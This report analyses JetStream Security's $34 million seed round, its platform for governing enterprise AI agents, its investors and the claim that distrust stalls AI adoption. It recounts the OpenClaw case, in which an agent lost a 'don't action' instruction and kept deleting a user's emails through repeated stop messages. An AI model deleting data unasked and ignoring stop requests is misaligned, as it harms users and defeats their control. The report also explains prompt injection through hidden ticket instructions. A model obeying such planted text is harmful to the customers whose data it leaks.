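# JetStream Security's $34 million seed round and its platform for governing AI agents

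## JetStream Security and the problem of AI agents at work

JetStream Security, a US startup, launched publicly on March 3, 2026 with $34 million in seed funding. Redpoint Ventures led the round. JetStream sells large organizations software for seeing and controlling what their AI agents do. The company calls its field AI governance, which in practice means keeping a list of the AI programs a business uses, deciding what each may do, and stopping any that do something else.

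### Agents, tool calls and keys

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, such as reading files, querying a database or sending email. The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text that responds to text with text. In a chatbot, the model answers a person's questions and the person decides what to do next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that agentic systems plan, decide and act toward a goal "rather than simply responding to individual prompts". The Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the other parts of an agent as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

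The model can only produce text, so ordinary software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions. The software gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as "search the inbox for messages from last week", the software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. Each such request to another program is a tool call. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something outside the loop interrupts it.

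AI agents' tools need connectors, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Its developers compare it to a USB-C port, which fits many devices. An MCP server is the connector software. It gives an agent data to read and functions to run, and passes the agent's calls on to the underlying database or mail system.

Before that system carries out a request, it normally checks an access key, a secret string that works as a password for programs. Anyone who has the key can use it, including a thief. The key belongs to an account, and an account that represents software instead of a person is called a non-human identity. Companies had many of these long before AI, such as the accounts that nightly backup jobs use to log in. Agents add more, and unlike a backup job, an agent decides as it goes what to do with its access.

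### A support agent, and four questions about it

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support, and a customer writes that the company charged her twice in October. The agent reads her ticket, retrieves her record from the customer database through an MCP server, finds the two charges, and emails her to promise a refund. It makes three tool calls, to the ticket system, the database and the mail system, and each system checks a key. The company rents the model from an AI provider, which bills the usage to another key.

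In *Cybersecurity Heavyweights Launch JetStream with $34M Seed Round* (2026), JetStream Security wrote that most technology leaders cannot say what data their AI systems access, how the systems behave, who is accountable when there is an incident, or what they really cost. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and the release cites no survey of those four questions. In the accompanying blog post, *Cleared for Takeoff* (2026), the company presents the list as what it keeps hearing from chief executives and from heads of IT and security. Still, the support agent is an ordinary case, and it makes it fairly easy to see how a competent manager could be unable to answer these questions.

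The agent needs order histories, but whoever set up its database account may have given it access to the whole customer table, including payment details, because that was quicker than working out which columns the job required. The agent can then read far more than its task requires, and nobody notices as long as the refunds go out. The launch post describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which an agent reads customer data outside its scope for weeks with no audit trail and no owner.

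Logs don't record enough to establish who is accountable for an agent's actions. A database log records that a certain service account ran a query at 10:42, but not the person on whose behalf it ran. If three agents share the account, nobody can tell from the log which one ran the query. The developer who created the account may have left the company.

An agent's behavior is harder to govern because a model chooses its steps anew for every ticket, whereas a conventional program follows steps that a reviewer can read in advance. Strangers also write the tickets, so an attacker can hide instructions in one and hope that the model follows them, a trick known as prompt injection. In a survey of the risks of AI assistants, Krebs on Security (2026) cites a rule of thumb from the software developer Simon Willison that a system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted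 content and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The support agent meets all three conditions because its job involves private customer records, untrusted tickets and outgoing email. Its designers cannot remove any of these without giving up part of what they built it for.

AI providers generally charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. The agent sends the model a growing record at every turn of the loop, so a complicated complaint can cost many times as much as a simple one. If several teams share a provider key, the bill may show only their combined total.

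Of the four problems, only behavior is really new. Over-broad accounts, anonymous log entries and puzzling cloud bills have troubled IT departments for years, and agents mostly make them worse by multiplying the accounts. JetStream Security's *JetStream Announces Clearance, an AI Zero Trust Reasoning Engine* (2026) describes businesses with tens of thousands of employees preparing to run hundreds of thousands of agents, though the company has an obvious interest in that forecast coming true.

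A manager can ask these questions only about AI that the company knows it has. Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge. *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI's governance gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports two common forms that JetStream co-founder Jared Phipps described to the magazine Fortune: employees paste confidential material into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, and developers download AI plug-ins with security holes from the internet. If somebody on the support desk had built the refund agent with a personal account, it would also be shadow AI.

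### The OpenClaw example

In Fortune, Nolan introduced JetStream through the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that had recently gone viral. She wrote that security researchers had found over 30,000 exposed instances of it within weeks, and that a Meta AI safety researcher had watched it delete her inbox before she could stop it. First-hand accounts of both mostly support what Nolan wrote, though some of it is overstated.

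OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine and acts through email, calendars and chat apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw by the end of that week. The security researcher João Cruz points out that it differs little from a ChatGPT window when only a model is attached. Connecting it to a user's other services makes it both more powerful and more dangerous.

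The figure of 30,000 matches Cruz's count at the security-ratings firm Bitsight. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes scanning the entire internet once a day, from January 27 to February 8, on the program's default port. He counted more than 30,000 distinct instances across those scans, but fewer were online on any one day because people were constantly starting and abandoning installations. Censys, which also maps the internet, saw 21,639 on January 31. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses and judged 63% of the deployments vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

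"Exposed" means that a stranger could reach the assistant's control panel, though not necessarily get in. Most of the instances that Censys saw still required a token, a kind of password, but this can be weak protection, since Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as a token. Some users also routed outside traffic through a second program that made every visitor look local, which could leave the panel with no login at all. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, warned that this sort of misconfiguration lets an outsider read every credential the agent uses. Krebs on Security reports that he found hundreds of such servers in a cursory search. Tens of thousands of panels were reachable and at least hundreds were open, but nobody has a good count of the open ones.

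It is even less clear how many of them were in businesses. Cruz traced some instances to healthcare, finance, insurance and government. The technology sector had the most, but that sector includes hosting companies, where a hobbyist can rent a server for five dollars.

The deleted inbox belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose posts Willison (2026) reproduced on February 23. She had asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session because the model can take in only so much text at once. The condensed version kept the task but left out her instruction to wait.

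A screenshot shows the agent issuing commands to clear out everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. It also shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The commands kept coming until she ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. None of her messages was just the word "stop", which readers later told her is OpenClaw's built-in stop command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

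Fortune's wording is a little too strong, because Yue did stop the agent, though late. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails, while the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete them. All the details come from Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake".

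The episode is also an imperfect argument for corporate software, because the mailbox was personal and the agent ran on Yue's own Mac mini, so an employer's inventory might not have included either. But it illustrates well a problem that applies equally to the support agent. An instruction in the chat is just more text for the model to read, and it can get lost. If Yue's agent had held a key that let it read mail but not delete it, it could not have deleted her messages even after losing the instruction. JetStream's case rests on this kind of control, which sits outside the model and works whether or not the model follows instructions.

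### The founders

JetStream's founders come from companies that sell similar products for protecting computers. The two best-known, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, make software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack and intervenes when it finds one. According to the biographies in JetStream Security's *About JetStream* (2026), three of the four founders worked at SentinelOne.

Raj Rajamani, the chief executive, was chief product officer at SentinelOne from 2017 to 2022 and at CrowdStrike from 2023 to 2025. Jared Phipps, the chief operating officer, ran sales and solution engineering at SentinelOne from 2018 to 2024. He was also chief revenue officer at two smaller security firms, Dazz and Reach Security, and his earlier career included time in the US Air Force. Venu Vissamsetty, the chief architect, spent more than a decade at McAfee working on intrusion prevention, then co-founded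 Attivo Networks, which built tools for spotting attackers who misuse legitimate accounts. SentinelOne bought Attivo for $616 million, and Vissamsetty stayed on as a vice president of engineering until 2024. His background is the most relevant to AI agents, because an agent that misuses its legitimate access poses much the same problem as the attackers Attivo's tools were built to spot.

Unlike the others, Jatheen "AJ" Anand, the chief technology officer, came from data storage and cloud infrastructure. He held senior roles at Cohesity, Veritas and Symantec, and led engineering at Lightning AI in 2022 and 2023 and at the software company Khoros until 2025.

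The founders started JetStream in 2025 and kept it out of public view until the launch, according to Alspach (2026), in *How JetStream Aims To Build A 'Lasting' AI Security Platform*. By March 2026 the company had around 40 employees. Fortune and the launch release place it in San Francisco, but its product papers from the same month list an address in Santa Clara. Rajamani told Nolan that he wants JetStream to become the CrowdStrike of AI governance. CrowdStrike's investment fund is one of its backers.

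The platform they launched has six named parts (JetStream Security, *JetStream AI Blueprints™*, 2026): AI Manifest (an inventory), AI Blueprints (maps of individual AI workflows), AI Drift Detection, Identity Broker, Key Broker, and AI Hub (now called AI Gateway). In September 2026 JetStream announced a seventh, Clearance, which decides whether to allow an agent's actions before they run.

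## The $34 million seed round and its investors

### What JetStream disclosed

JetStream announced the round on the day it launched. Redpoint led the round. It dates its first investment in the company to 2026 and lists Erica Brescia and Jordan Segall as the leads on the deal. The CrowdStrike Falcon Fund and angel investors also took part. JetStream named three of the angel investors: George Kurtz, co-founder and chief executive of CrowdStrike; Assaf Rappaport, co-founder and chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz; and Frederic Kerrest, co-founder and vice-chairman of Okta, which makes software for managing logins. JetStream plans to spend the money on its engineering, product, and sales and marketing teams, but did not say how much each would get.

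JetStream Security wrote in its launch release that the round was "massively over-subscribed", meaning that investors offered more than the company wanted to take, and that it "closed in a matter of weeks". JetStream gave no figure to support "massively", although Arghire repeated "oversubscribed" as fact in *AI Security Firm JetStream Launches With $34 Million in Seed Funding*. Redpoint's date of 2026 is consistent with a quick deal, since the launch came only nine weeks into the year, but talks could have begun in 2025. JetStream also took the speed as a sign of strong demand from enterprises, but a fast closing is evidence only of investors' interest.

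The launch announcements omit JetStream's valuation and revenue, how much each investor contributed, whether anyone received a board seat, and how the company had paid its staff before Redpoint's money arrived. There was no sign of a second round by the autumn. JetStream's September announcement, *JetStream Announces Clearance, a Reasoning Engine That Authorizes Every AI Agent Action*, listed only Redpoint and the Falcon Fund as backers, and Alspach still cited only the $34 million on October 19.

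### How a seed round works, and how large this one was

In a seed round, a young company raises money by selling new shares, or a promise of future shares, to outside investors. The price implies a value for the whole company. If investors pay $4 million for a fifth of the shares, the company's value after the deal, or post-money valuation, is $20 million. Subtracting the $4 million of new cash gives a pre-money valuation of $16 million. The founders and staff keep the same number of shares, but those shares are now a smaller part of the total, which is called dilution.

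A post-money valuation differs somewhat from what a buyer would pay. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before anyone else gets paid. JetStream has not published its terms, but on the usual ones, if a buyer paid only $34 million for the company, the investors could take all of it and leave the founders with nothing.

Later rounds are named by letter, starting with Series A, and investors generally expect more proof at each one. A company may raise a seed round with little more than a prototype, but by Series A it needs sales. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that the old rule of thumb for a Series A was about $1 million in annual recurring revenue. DataTribe, which invests in young security companies, now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million.

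"Seed" therefore describes a stage, and the amounts vary enormously. The best general figures come from Carta, whose software startups use to record who owns their shares. Walker (2026), in *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds*, gives medians for software companies that raised money in roughly the first half of 2026:

| Round | Median amount raised | Median valuation |
|---|---|---|
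| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | $391 million |
| JetStream's seed | $34 million | not disclosed |

JetStream raised about eight times the median seed round and more than the typical software company raises at Series B. Pipeline Road (2026), using Crunchbase data, reports that rounds of $10 million or more made up 9% of US seed deals in 2025, or around 360 deals, up from 2% in 2018. JetStream's round was unusual even among these, at more than three times the $10 million threshold.

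The gap is smaller within cybersecurity, though still wide. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) reports a median of $7.6 million across 251 early-stage and Series A rounds in the first half of the year. The median for seed rounds alone is probably lower, since that figure includes Series A rounds. Some security startups raised more than JetStream at the same stage. Two days after JetStream's launch, *Introducing Cylake* (Chandna, 2026) reported that the venture firm Greylock had led a $45 million seed round in Cylake, whose founders are also industry veterans. In June, SecurityWeek reported a $100 million seed round for Ent, which makes software that interprets what users and agents are about to do.

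AI security companies took 40% of the cybersecurity financing that Momentum Cyber tracked in the first half of 2026. DataTribe found that they made up close to a quarter of cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter, and that all but one of them focused on securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). Their share of seed deals was above a third by the third quarter. The size of JetStream's round probably reflects both investor enthusiasm for AI security and the company's own merits, though nobody outside the deal can tell how much each contributed.

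Valuations were also rising for startups in general. Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, reported that Carta's median post-money valuation for seed rounds rose from $16 million in late 2023 to $18 million a year later and $24 million in the last quarter of 2025. *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, shows a sharper peak. Its median pre-money valuation for seed rounds reached $35 million in the first quarter of 2026, when JetStream announced its deal, and fell to $23 million in the second, so JetStream seems to have sold shares at a good time.

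### Two hypothetical calculations

Nobody has published JetStream's valuation, but the size of the round allows a rough estimate. If the investors received 15%, 20% or 25% of the company for their $34 million, the post-money valuation would be about $227 million, $170 million or $136 million, respectively. At 18%, the median share that software companies sold in Carta's seed-round data, it would be about $189 million.

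A useful comparison is Geordie AI, a London startup that also governs AI agents. It raised $30 million in May at a post-money valuation of about $180 million, which Fortune (2026) calculated from British company filings, so its investors received about a sixth of the company. If JetStream's investors received the same share, JetStream would be worth about $204 million. However, Geordie's round was a Series A, and the company had already raised $6.5 million.

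All of these values are well above Carta's median for a Series A, let alone a seed round. They would also put JetStream near the top of the seed market. Walker reports that the top 5% of seed valuations started at $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 and at $200.4 million a year later. He expects that most of the companies at the top will not turn out to be worth the increase.

A high seed valuation makes the next round harder to raise. If JetStream's investors valued it at $170 million, that is over twice what a typical software company is worth at its Series A, and JetStream would have to persuade new investors that it was worth even more. Otherwise it would have to raise money at a lower valuation. Such a down round dilutes founders and staff more heavily and tends to worry customers. Competition for Series A rounds is also growing. Zorz notes that the number of deals has barely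 changed since early 2025, while the number of seed-funded companies waiting for one keeps rising.

The second hypothetical is about how long the money will last. If each of JetStream's 40 or so employees costs an assumed $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the company spends $12 million a year and the $34 million lasts two years and ten months, until the start of 2029. But JetStream raised the money to hire, and with 80 employees from the first day, the money would run out after 17 months, in August 2027. The actual date depends on how fast the company hires, what its customers pay, and its bills for cloud computing and AI models, which neither estimate includes. Startups normally look for new money well before they run out, so JetStream will probably need another round or substantial revenue sometime in 2027 or 2028.

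### Redpoint's reasons

Redpoint has invested in technology startups since 1999, including Snowflake, Stripe and Twilio. Like other venture funds, it pools money from outside investors, buys stakes in many young companies, and profits when one is acquired or goes public. Most stakes return little, so the fund depends on a few that return a great deal.

In JetStream's launch release, Brescia, a managing director at Redpoint, explained the firm's investment. She argued that AI is changing faster than most enterprises can safely absorb, and said the product addresses major challenges. She gave at least as much weight to the founders, whom she called "operators who've previously been ahead of every major security shift". Redpoint trusts them to stay ahead as agents change how organizations work.

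Betting on the team is reasonable at this stage, since a newly launched product has almost no record to examine. The founders had sold security software to large organizations before and had some experience of building such a business from an early stage. TBPN Digest's *JetStream Security emerges from stealth with $34M seed* (2026), which summarizes an interview Rajamani gave to the technology talk show TBPN on launch day, reports that nearly all of the first 40 employees had worked with one another before, a point in the team's favor that Brescia did not mention. A team like that is less likely to break up in its first year. The summary is rough, however, and no other account supports its claim that the Falcon Fund led the round together with Redpoint.

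Still, "every major security shift" is press-release language, and Brescia named none of the shifts. The founders' experience with earlier products also only partly applies. They know how to sell to a bank's head of security and how to run software on a hundred thousand machines, but it is a newer question whether anyone can specify in advance what an AI agent should do and reliably detect when it does something else.

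Redpoint later put JetStream on its 2026 InfraRed 100, an annual list of private companies that build infrastructure for AI. In a post about the listing, JetStream called it "a signal about where enterprise AI is headed". Redpoint owns part of JetStream and benefits from its good reputation, so outsiders learn nothing about Redpoint's opinion from the listing that they couldn't already learn from the investment.

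### CrowdStrike as investor, partner and possible rival

The Falcon Fund, named after CrowdStrike's Falcon platform, is the company's vehicle for investing in startups. Redpoint needs its shares in JetStream to rise in value. A corporate investor such as CrowdStrike wants that too, but it can also learn early about a new market, encourage startups to build products that work with its own, and get to know companies it might later buy. CrowdStrike's startup accelerator has a similar purpose. Villamil (2026) reports in *AI-powered DLP gets a second act with Jazz and CrowdStrike* that Jazz, the accelerator's 2026 winner, makes software that stops confidential data from leaking and now offers it through Falcon Foundry, part of CrowdStrike's platform. Customers who come to rely on Jazz inside Falcon have one more reason to keep paying for Falcon.

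A corporate investor like CrowdStrike's Falcon Fund can bring a startup customers and technical cooperation that a venture fund can't, but the startup loses some independence. CrowdStrike's competitors may hesitate to work with a company that CrowdStrike partly owns, or to bid for it. The risk is lower if the stake is small, but the size of the Falcon Fund's stake is not public.

According to TBPN Digest, Rajamani, who used to work at CrowdStrike, discussed the difficulties of adopting AI with Kurtz and the company's president, and these conversations helped set JetStream's direction. Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, then invested personally alongside the company's fund, so he has a private financial interest in a startup that CrowdStrike also backs and promotes. JetStream disclosed both investments from the start, and neither is improper on its face. But they are closer to one endorsement than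 two, and it comes from people who already knew and had employed JetStream's chief executive.

CrowdStrike has since become a commercial partner. In June 2026 it extended Falcon AI Detection and Response, its product for spotting attacks on AI systems, to a group of AI gateways. A gateway is a server through which a company routes its requests to AI models and tools, so that it can log, limit or block them. Once connected to a gateway, CrowdStrike's software can inspect a prompt before it reaches the model and block or rewrite a risky response on the way back. This description comes from *The AI Gateway Isn't a Cost Play. It's a Control Plane*, by Hui, who runs sales engineering at JetStream.

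Hui lists five partners in that program: Databricks, Google Cloud, LiteLLM, Microsoft Azure and JetStream. JetStream has no special position among them. LiteLLM's gateway is an alternative to JetStream's, and Hui tells readers that they can build the setup he recommends with LiteLLM. CrowdStrike invested in one gateway maker and then connected its own product to several, which is sensible for a company that wants to sell security to the customers of all of them.

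The partnership went further in September, when CrowdStrike included JetStream in a new AI Partner Specialization. CrowdStrike launched it at Fal.Con, its Las Vegas conference, where JetStream was demonstrating Clearance. JetStream did not explain in its announcement what a company must do to qualify. The designation is good evidence that the two companies sell together, but it would be evidence about the software's quality only if CrowdStrike had tested the software against a published standard.

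CrowdStrike also sells AI security products and has been buying companies to add more. Momentum Cyber lists two deals from January 2026, less than two months before JetStream's launch. CrowdStrike paid $740 million for SGNL, whose technology maps identities and what they can access, and $420 million for Seraphic, which Momentum Cyber classes under digital channel security. The SGNL deal is closer to JetStream's business, because Momentum Cyber describes the deal's purpose as identity protection for the AI era, and JetStream also sells software that tracks and controls the identities behind agents.

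JetStream's answer is that "detection and authorization are different jobs". It says products such as CrowdStrike's detect what an agent did and respond quickly, while Clearance steps in beforehand, and that a customer should want both. The jobs do differ, because a detection product looks for signs of an attack, whereas Clearance compares an action with a design the customer has approved, and an agent can break its employer's rules without an attacker. But CrowdStrike's software also does some prevention, so the line is less clear than JetStream suggests. By Hui's own description, the June integration lets that software stop a prompt before a model reads it.

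CrowdStrike could add its own authorization features. JetStream would then compete with one of its shareholders, which already sells to many of the same security departments. CrowdStrike could also buy JetStream. Momentum Cyber counted 29 acquisitions of AI security companies in the first half of 2026 and expects more, so a sale would not be unusual. The founders told Alspach that they are not looking for a quick exit, but their plans could change, and investors who want their money back may eventually disagree.

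### What the backers could check

JetStream Security's website introduces its investors under the heading "Backed by Operators Who've Built the Future". The heads of CrowdStrike and Wiz invested their own money, which gives some reason to think the product is sound but does not prove it.

Kurtz had watched Rajamani run CrowdStrike's product organization, which is better information than a reference check. Rappaport and Kerrest built companies that sell to the same heads of IT and security as JetStream, so they have a good sense of which problems these buyers will pay to solve. Okta has since moved in this direction too, announcing in July 2026 that it would buy Permiso, one of two acquisitions that month that Zorz describes as purchases of AI agent security. As lead investor, Redpoint may also have asked for a demonstration, called prospective customers and had an engineer read the code,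 although Brescia's statement mentions no test of the product.

None of the seed investors could examine in March how the software performs over months of ordinary use. The product was still in pilots and demonstrations then, according to TBPN Digest. A customer has to run it on real work for a long time to find out whether JetStream catches an agent that strays from its approved design without overwhelming the security team with false alarms. Clearance was still six months from its announcement, so the investors may have known of plans for it, but they can't have based their decision on how well it worked.

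Investors can also make a sound bet on a product that they expect to fail. To use invented numbers, an investor might buy in at a valuation of $170 million, believing that JetStream has one chance in ten of becoming worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected value is $500 million, almost three times the price, so the investment is attractive even after some allowance for later dilution and years of waiting. Walker makes a related point about venture funds in general, that the rare startups that pay back a whole fund can look identical, at a first meeting, to exciting ones that fail. Unlike a fund, a bank choosing software to control its agents has no portfolio of other bets to make up for a control that doesn't work.

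The investors' involvement also makes the evidence from early customers harder to interpret. According to TBPN Digest, the investors were introducing JetStream to potential customers at the time of the launch, which may explain how such a young company got meetings with Fortune 500 firms. A pilot that began with a shareholder's introduction is weaker evidence of the product's quality than one that a customer began after comparing several vendors.

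## Whether a lack of trust holds back AI in business

JetStream's founders are betting that large companies would use far more AI if they trusted it. Rajamani told Nolan that AI adoption is "not a technology challenge, it's a trust challenge", and in its launch release JetStream Security called lack of trust "the main blocker to wider adoption". The company's argument has four premises:

1. Businesses want AI in production, meaning in their real daily work, but most of their pilot projects never get that far.
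2. Pilots stall mainly because the people who must approve them don't trust them, and not because the technology falls short.
3. Trust requires governance. A company has to see what an AI system does, know who answers for it, and be able to control it.
4. Software can supply that governance.

Most of the argument for JetStream's software depends on the claim that distrust holds back AI in business. If AI pilots stall for other reasons, they could remain stalled even if the software works as advertised.

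The company's direct evidence for that claim is its founders' experience. In the launch post, JetStream Security wrote that its founders had seen heads of security cancel pilots because they couldn't answer the board's questions, and engineers withdraw agents that they knew worked. This surely happens, but people who have spent their careers in security see the pilots that fail a security review, and seldom those that are cancelled because a finance director finds no savings. The company's Blueprints paper calls lack of trust only "a major barrier", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

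### Trust, governance, security and compliance

In this argument, trust means being willing to rely on a system when its mistakes would matter. Governance means setting limits for AI, checking that it stays within them, and making someone responsible for it. Security means protecting a system from people who try to misuse it or break into it. Compliance means meeting the laws, contracts and standards that apply.

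The customer support agent could have any of these without the others. If it has a named owner, a written scope and complete logs, it is well governed, but it is not secure, because a ticket with hidden instructions might still trick it into emailing one customer's record to another. If engineers fix that flaw, the agent may still break the law by keeping customers' messages longer than privacy rules allow. If the lawyers fix that, the agent could pass every audit and still promise the wrong refund in one case out of twenty, so the support manager would be right not to trust it.

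Trust can also be unfounded. A team that has watched the agent handle easy tickets for months may rely on it completely, even though nobody has checked what its database account can access.

The wrong refunds also show a weakness in Rajamani's slogan. The manager distrusts the agent because it makes mistakes, so the company has both a trust problem and a technology problem, and better records of the mistakes would not solve either.

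### Where the company's figures come from

JetStream's launch announcements give several statistics without sources, but the numbers and wording match published surveys closely enough to identify most of the sources. The figures on chief executives almost certainly come from BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), and the one on experiments in production from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). JetStream did credit a figure in its Blueprints paper to a survey by the bank UBS, which Palumbo described for Barron's in *AI-Development Spending Is Huge. Why Few Organizations Are Using It*. Nolan's article cites "some research" for a figure of around 70%, which is probably the 69% from a survey by the research firm Gartner (2025).

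| Figure | Probable source | Who answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of CEOs optimistic about returns on AI; half see their jobs at risk | BCG | 640 CEOs, out of 2,360 executives in 16 markets | Published January 2026 |
| 25% of organizations have most AI experiments in production | Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | August–September 2025 |
| 17% of enterprises operate AI at scale | UBS, in Palumbo's account | IT executives at 130 organizations | Published December 2025 |
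| About 70% of organizations believe they have shadow AI | Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | March–May 2025 |
| 93% of executives have difficulty with AI governance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

BCG and Deloitte sell AI advice to the kind of company they surveyed, and Gartner sells research to technology buyers. UBS writes for investors, so it has the least to gain from making governance look urgent.

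The 93% would mean little even with a source, since JetStream's phrase "experience challenges" covers anything from a minor annoyance to a cancelled project.

BCG asked CEOs whether they were more or less optimistic about AI's ability to deliver value than 12 months earlier, and 82% were more optimistic. JetStream's release accurately describes CEOs as "increasingly optimistic", but its blog post of the same day says that they "are optimistic". The 82% could include CEOs who still doubt AI's value, but less than they did a year earlier. When BCG asked CEOs directly how they felt about investing in AI, 52% of those in the US were confident that it would pay off.

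The jobs figure comes from a question about whether the CEO's "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". Half said yes. BCG later put this more strongly in a weekly brief, writing that half of CEOs say their job is on the line if AI does not pay off in 2026. JetStream's version follows the stronger wording.

Deloitte asked respondents to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments had moved into production, and 25% put it at 40% or more. JetStream described 40% or more as "the majority". The share of respondents who had moved more than half can't be higher than 25% and is probably lower, so the error makes businesses look more successful than they were and weakens JetStream's case. JetStream also left out that 54% expected to reach 40% within three to six months. Besides, some experiments ought to fail, and a company that tries ten ideas cheaply and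 keeps three may be choosing well.

UBS's 17% is about 22 of 130 organizations, and even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be around six percentage points either way. The trend is more informative than the latest figure. UBS had found 6% in November 2023, 10% in May 2024 and 14% in March 2025. The first premise is broadly right, because most large organizations were not yet running AI at scale when JetStream launched, but the share that were had nearly tripled in two years without JetStream.

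Gartner's 69% includes both leaders who had evidence of shadow AI and those who only suspected it. Accounts also differ on which tools Gartner asked about. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control*, a security vendor's marketing page, describes them as prohibited, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner: 40% of Firms to Be Hit By Shadow AI Security Incidents* describes them only as public. The difference matters because a public tool such as ChatGPT is not shadow AI at a company that allows it.

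AI is widely used but has had limited financial impact, according to PPC Land's report on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Many respondents did see cost benefits from individual uses of AI, especially in software engineering, manufacturing and IT.

### Other reasons that pilots stall

The UBS survey, the only one JetStream names, is awkward for the company. Palumbo reports that the most common challenge, cited by 59% of respondents, was unclear return on investment. Karl Keirstead, who led the research, suggested that enterprises had yet to find a "killer use case" that would justify large spending. If that is right, companies leave agents in the pilot stage because the agents aren't worth the money, however well they are governed. JetStream's own summary of the survey lists unclear returns, security compliance, data quality and integration as the top reasons, and of these only security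 compliance is mainly a matter of trust.

Other research also points to returns and cost as obstacles. Domino Data Lab, which sells a platform for running AI, surveyed 639 AI leaders (Carrier Management, 2026). Returns failed to outpace investment at 57% of their companies, the same share as in 2025, although 93% of the leaders said they had become better at putting AI into production. Getting past the pilot stage evidently doesn't guarantee a profit. Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, for reasons including escalating costs and unclear business value (PPC Land).

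Poor data can stop a project that everyone trusts in principle. If the support agent's database holds two records for the same customer, the agent may find only one of two charges. In a survey by the IT services firm UST (2026), 44% of leaders named data quality as the main barrier to implementing AI. Yet 85% in the same survey called their data infrastructure very or fully prepared for large-scale AI, so executives' answers about their own companies aren't always consistent.

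Integration work partly overlaps with governance. Deloitte explains that a small team can run a pilot in a few months on cleaned-up data, cut off from the company's other systems. Moving to production requires infrastructure, maintenance and connections to those systems, as well as security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring. A project expected to take three months can take 18. JetStream could plausibly shorten the reviews, but much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Deloitte's respondents named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to bringing AI into existing workflows.

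Unreliable output may also hold back AI in business. Deloitte warns that a model that does well in testing may fail on unusual cases once thousands of people use it. Seetharaman, Mukherjee and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters in *Business leaders agree AI is the future* that executives "just wish it worked right now". Models have improved a good deal since then, so unreliable output may be less of an obstacle now.

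Surveys disagree about how executives' concerns about AI are changing. When BCG asked respondents for their top three, 53% chose data privacy and cybersecurity and 41% chose lack of control or understanding of AI decisions. Those shares had fallen by 12 and seven points since 2025, while the share choosing technological failure had risen by six points to 38%. This is the opposite of what JetStream's argument implies. But Bain's survey of 197 companies in the third quarter of 2025 found that concerns about data security and privacy had grown, while those about accuracy, returns and data readiness were easing slowly. BCG's sample is much larger, but neither survey settles the question.

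### The best evidence for the company

The strongest support for JetStream's view is Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The accounting and advisory firm surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026, and 46% named governance or compliance as a cause of AI underperformance or failure. Insufficient training came next at 31%, then data readiness at 23%.

However, the Journal of Accountancy reports that respondents were asked for up to three "organizational factors", so those whose model gave wrong answers, or whose project saved no money, may have had no suitable option. "Governance or compliance barriers" could also mean either that a company has too few controls to risk a launch or that its review committee takes six months to approve a project.

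There is some evidence of the slow-committee problem. In a survey of 200 executives and practitioners by Zapier, which sells automation software, 93% of leaders said governance constraints stop AI projects from reaching production "at least occasionally". That is a low bar, and the question differs from the one behind JetStream's 93%. In Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, managing approvals and exceptions tied with data compliance as the governance task that practitioners said takes the most daily judgment. JetStream Security's *Executives & Business Leaders* (2026) proposes to "replace policy with enforcement", so that software applies the rules while an agent runs and people have fewer documents to review. That would help a company whose reviewers are overworked more than one whose reviewers are correctly turning down bad projects.

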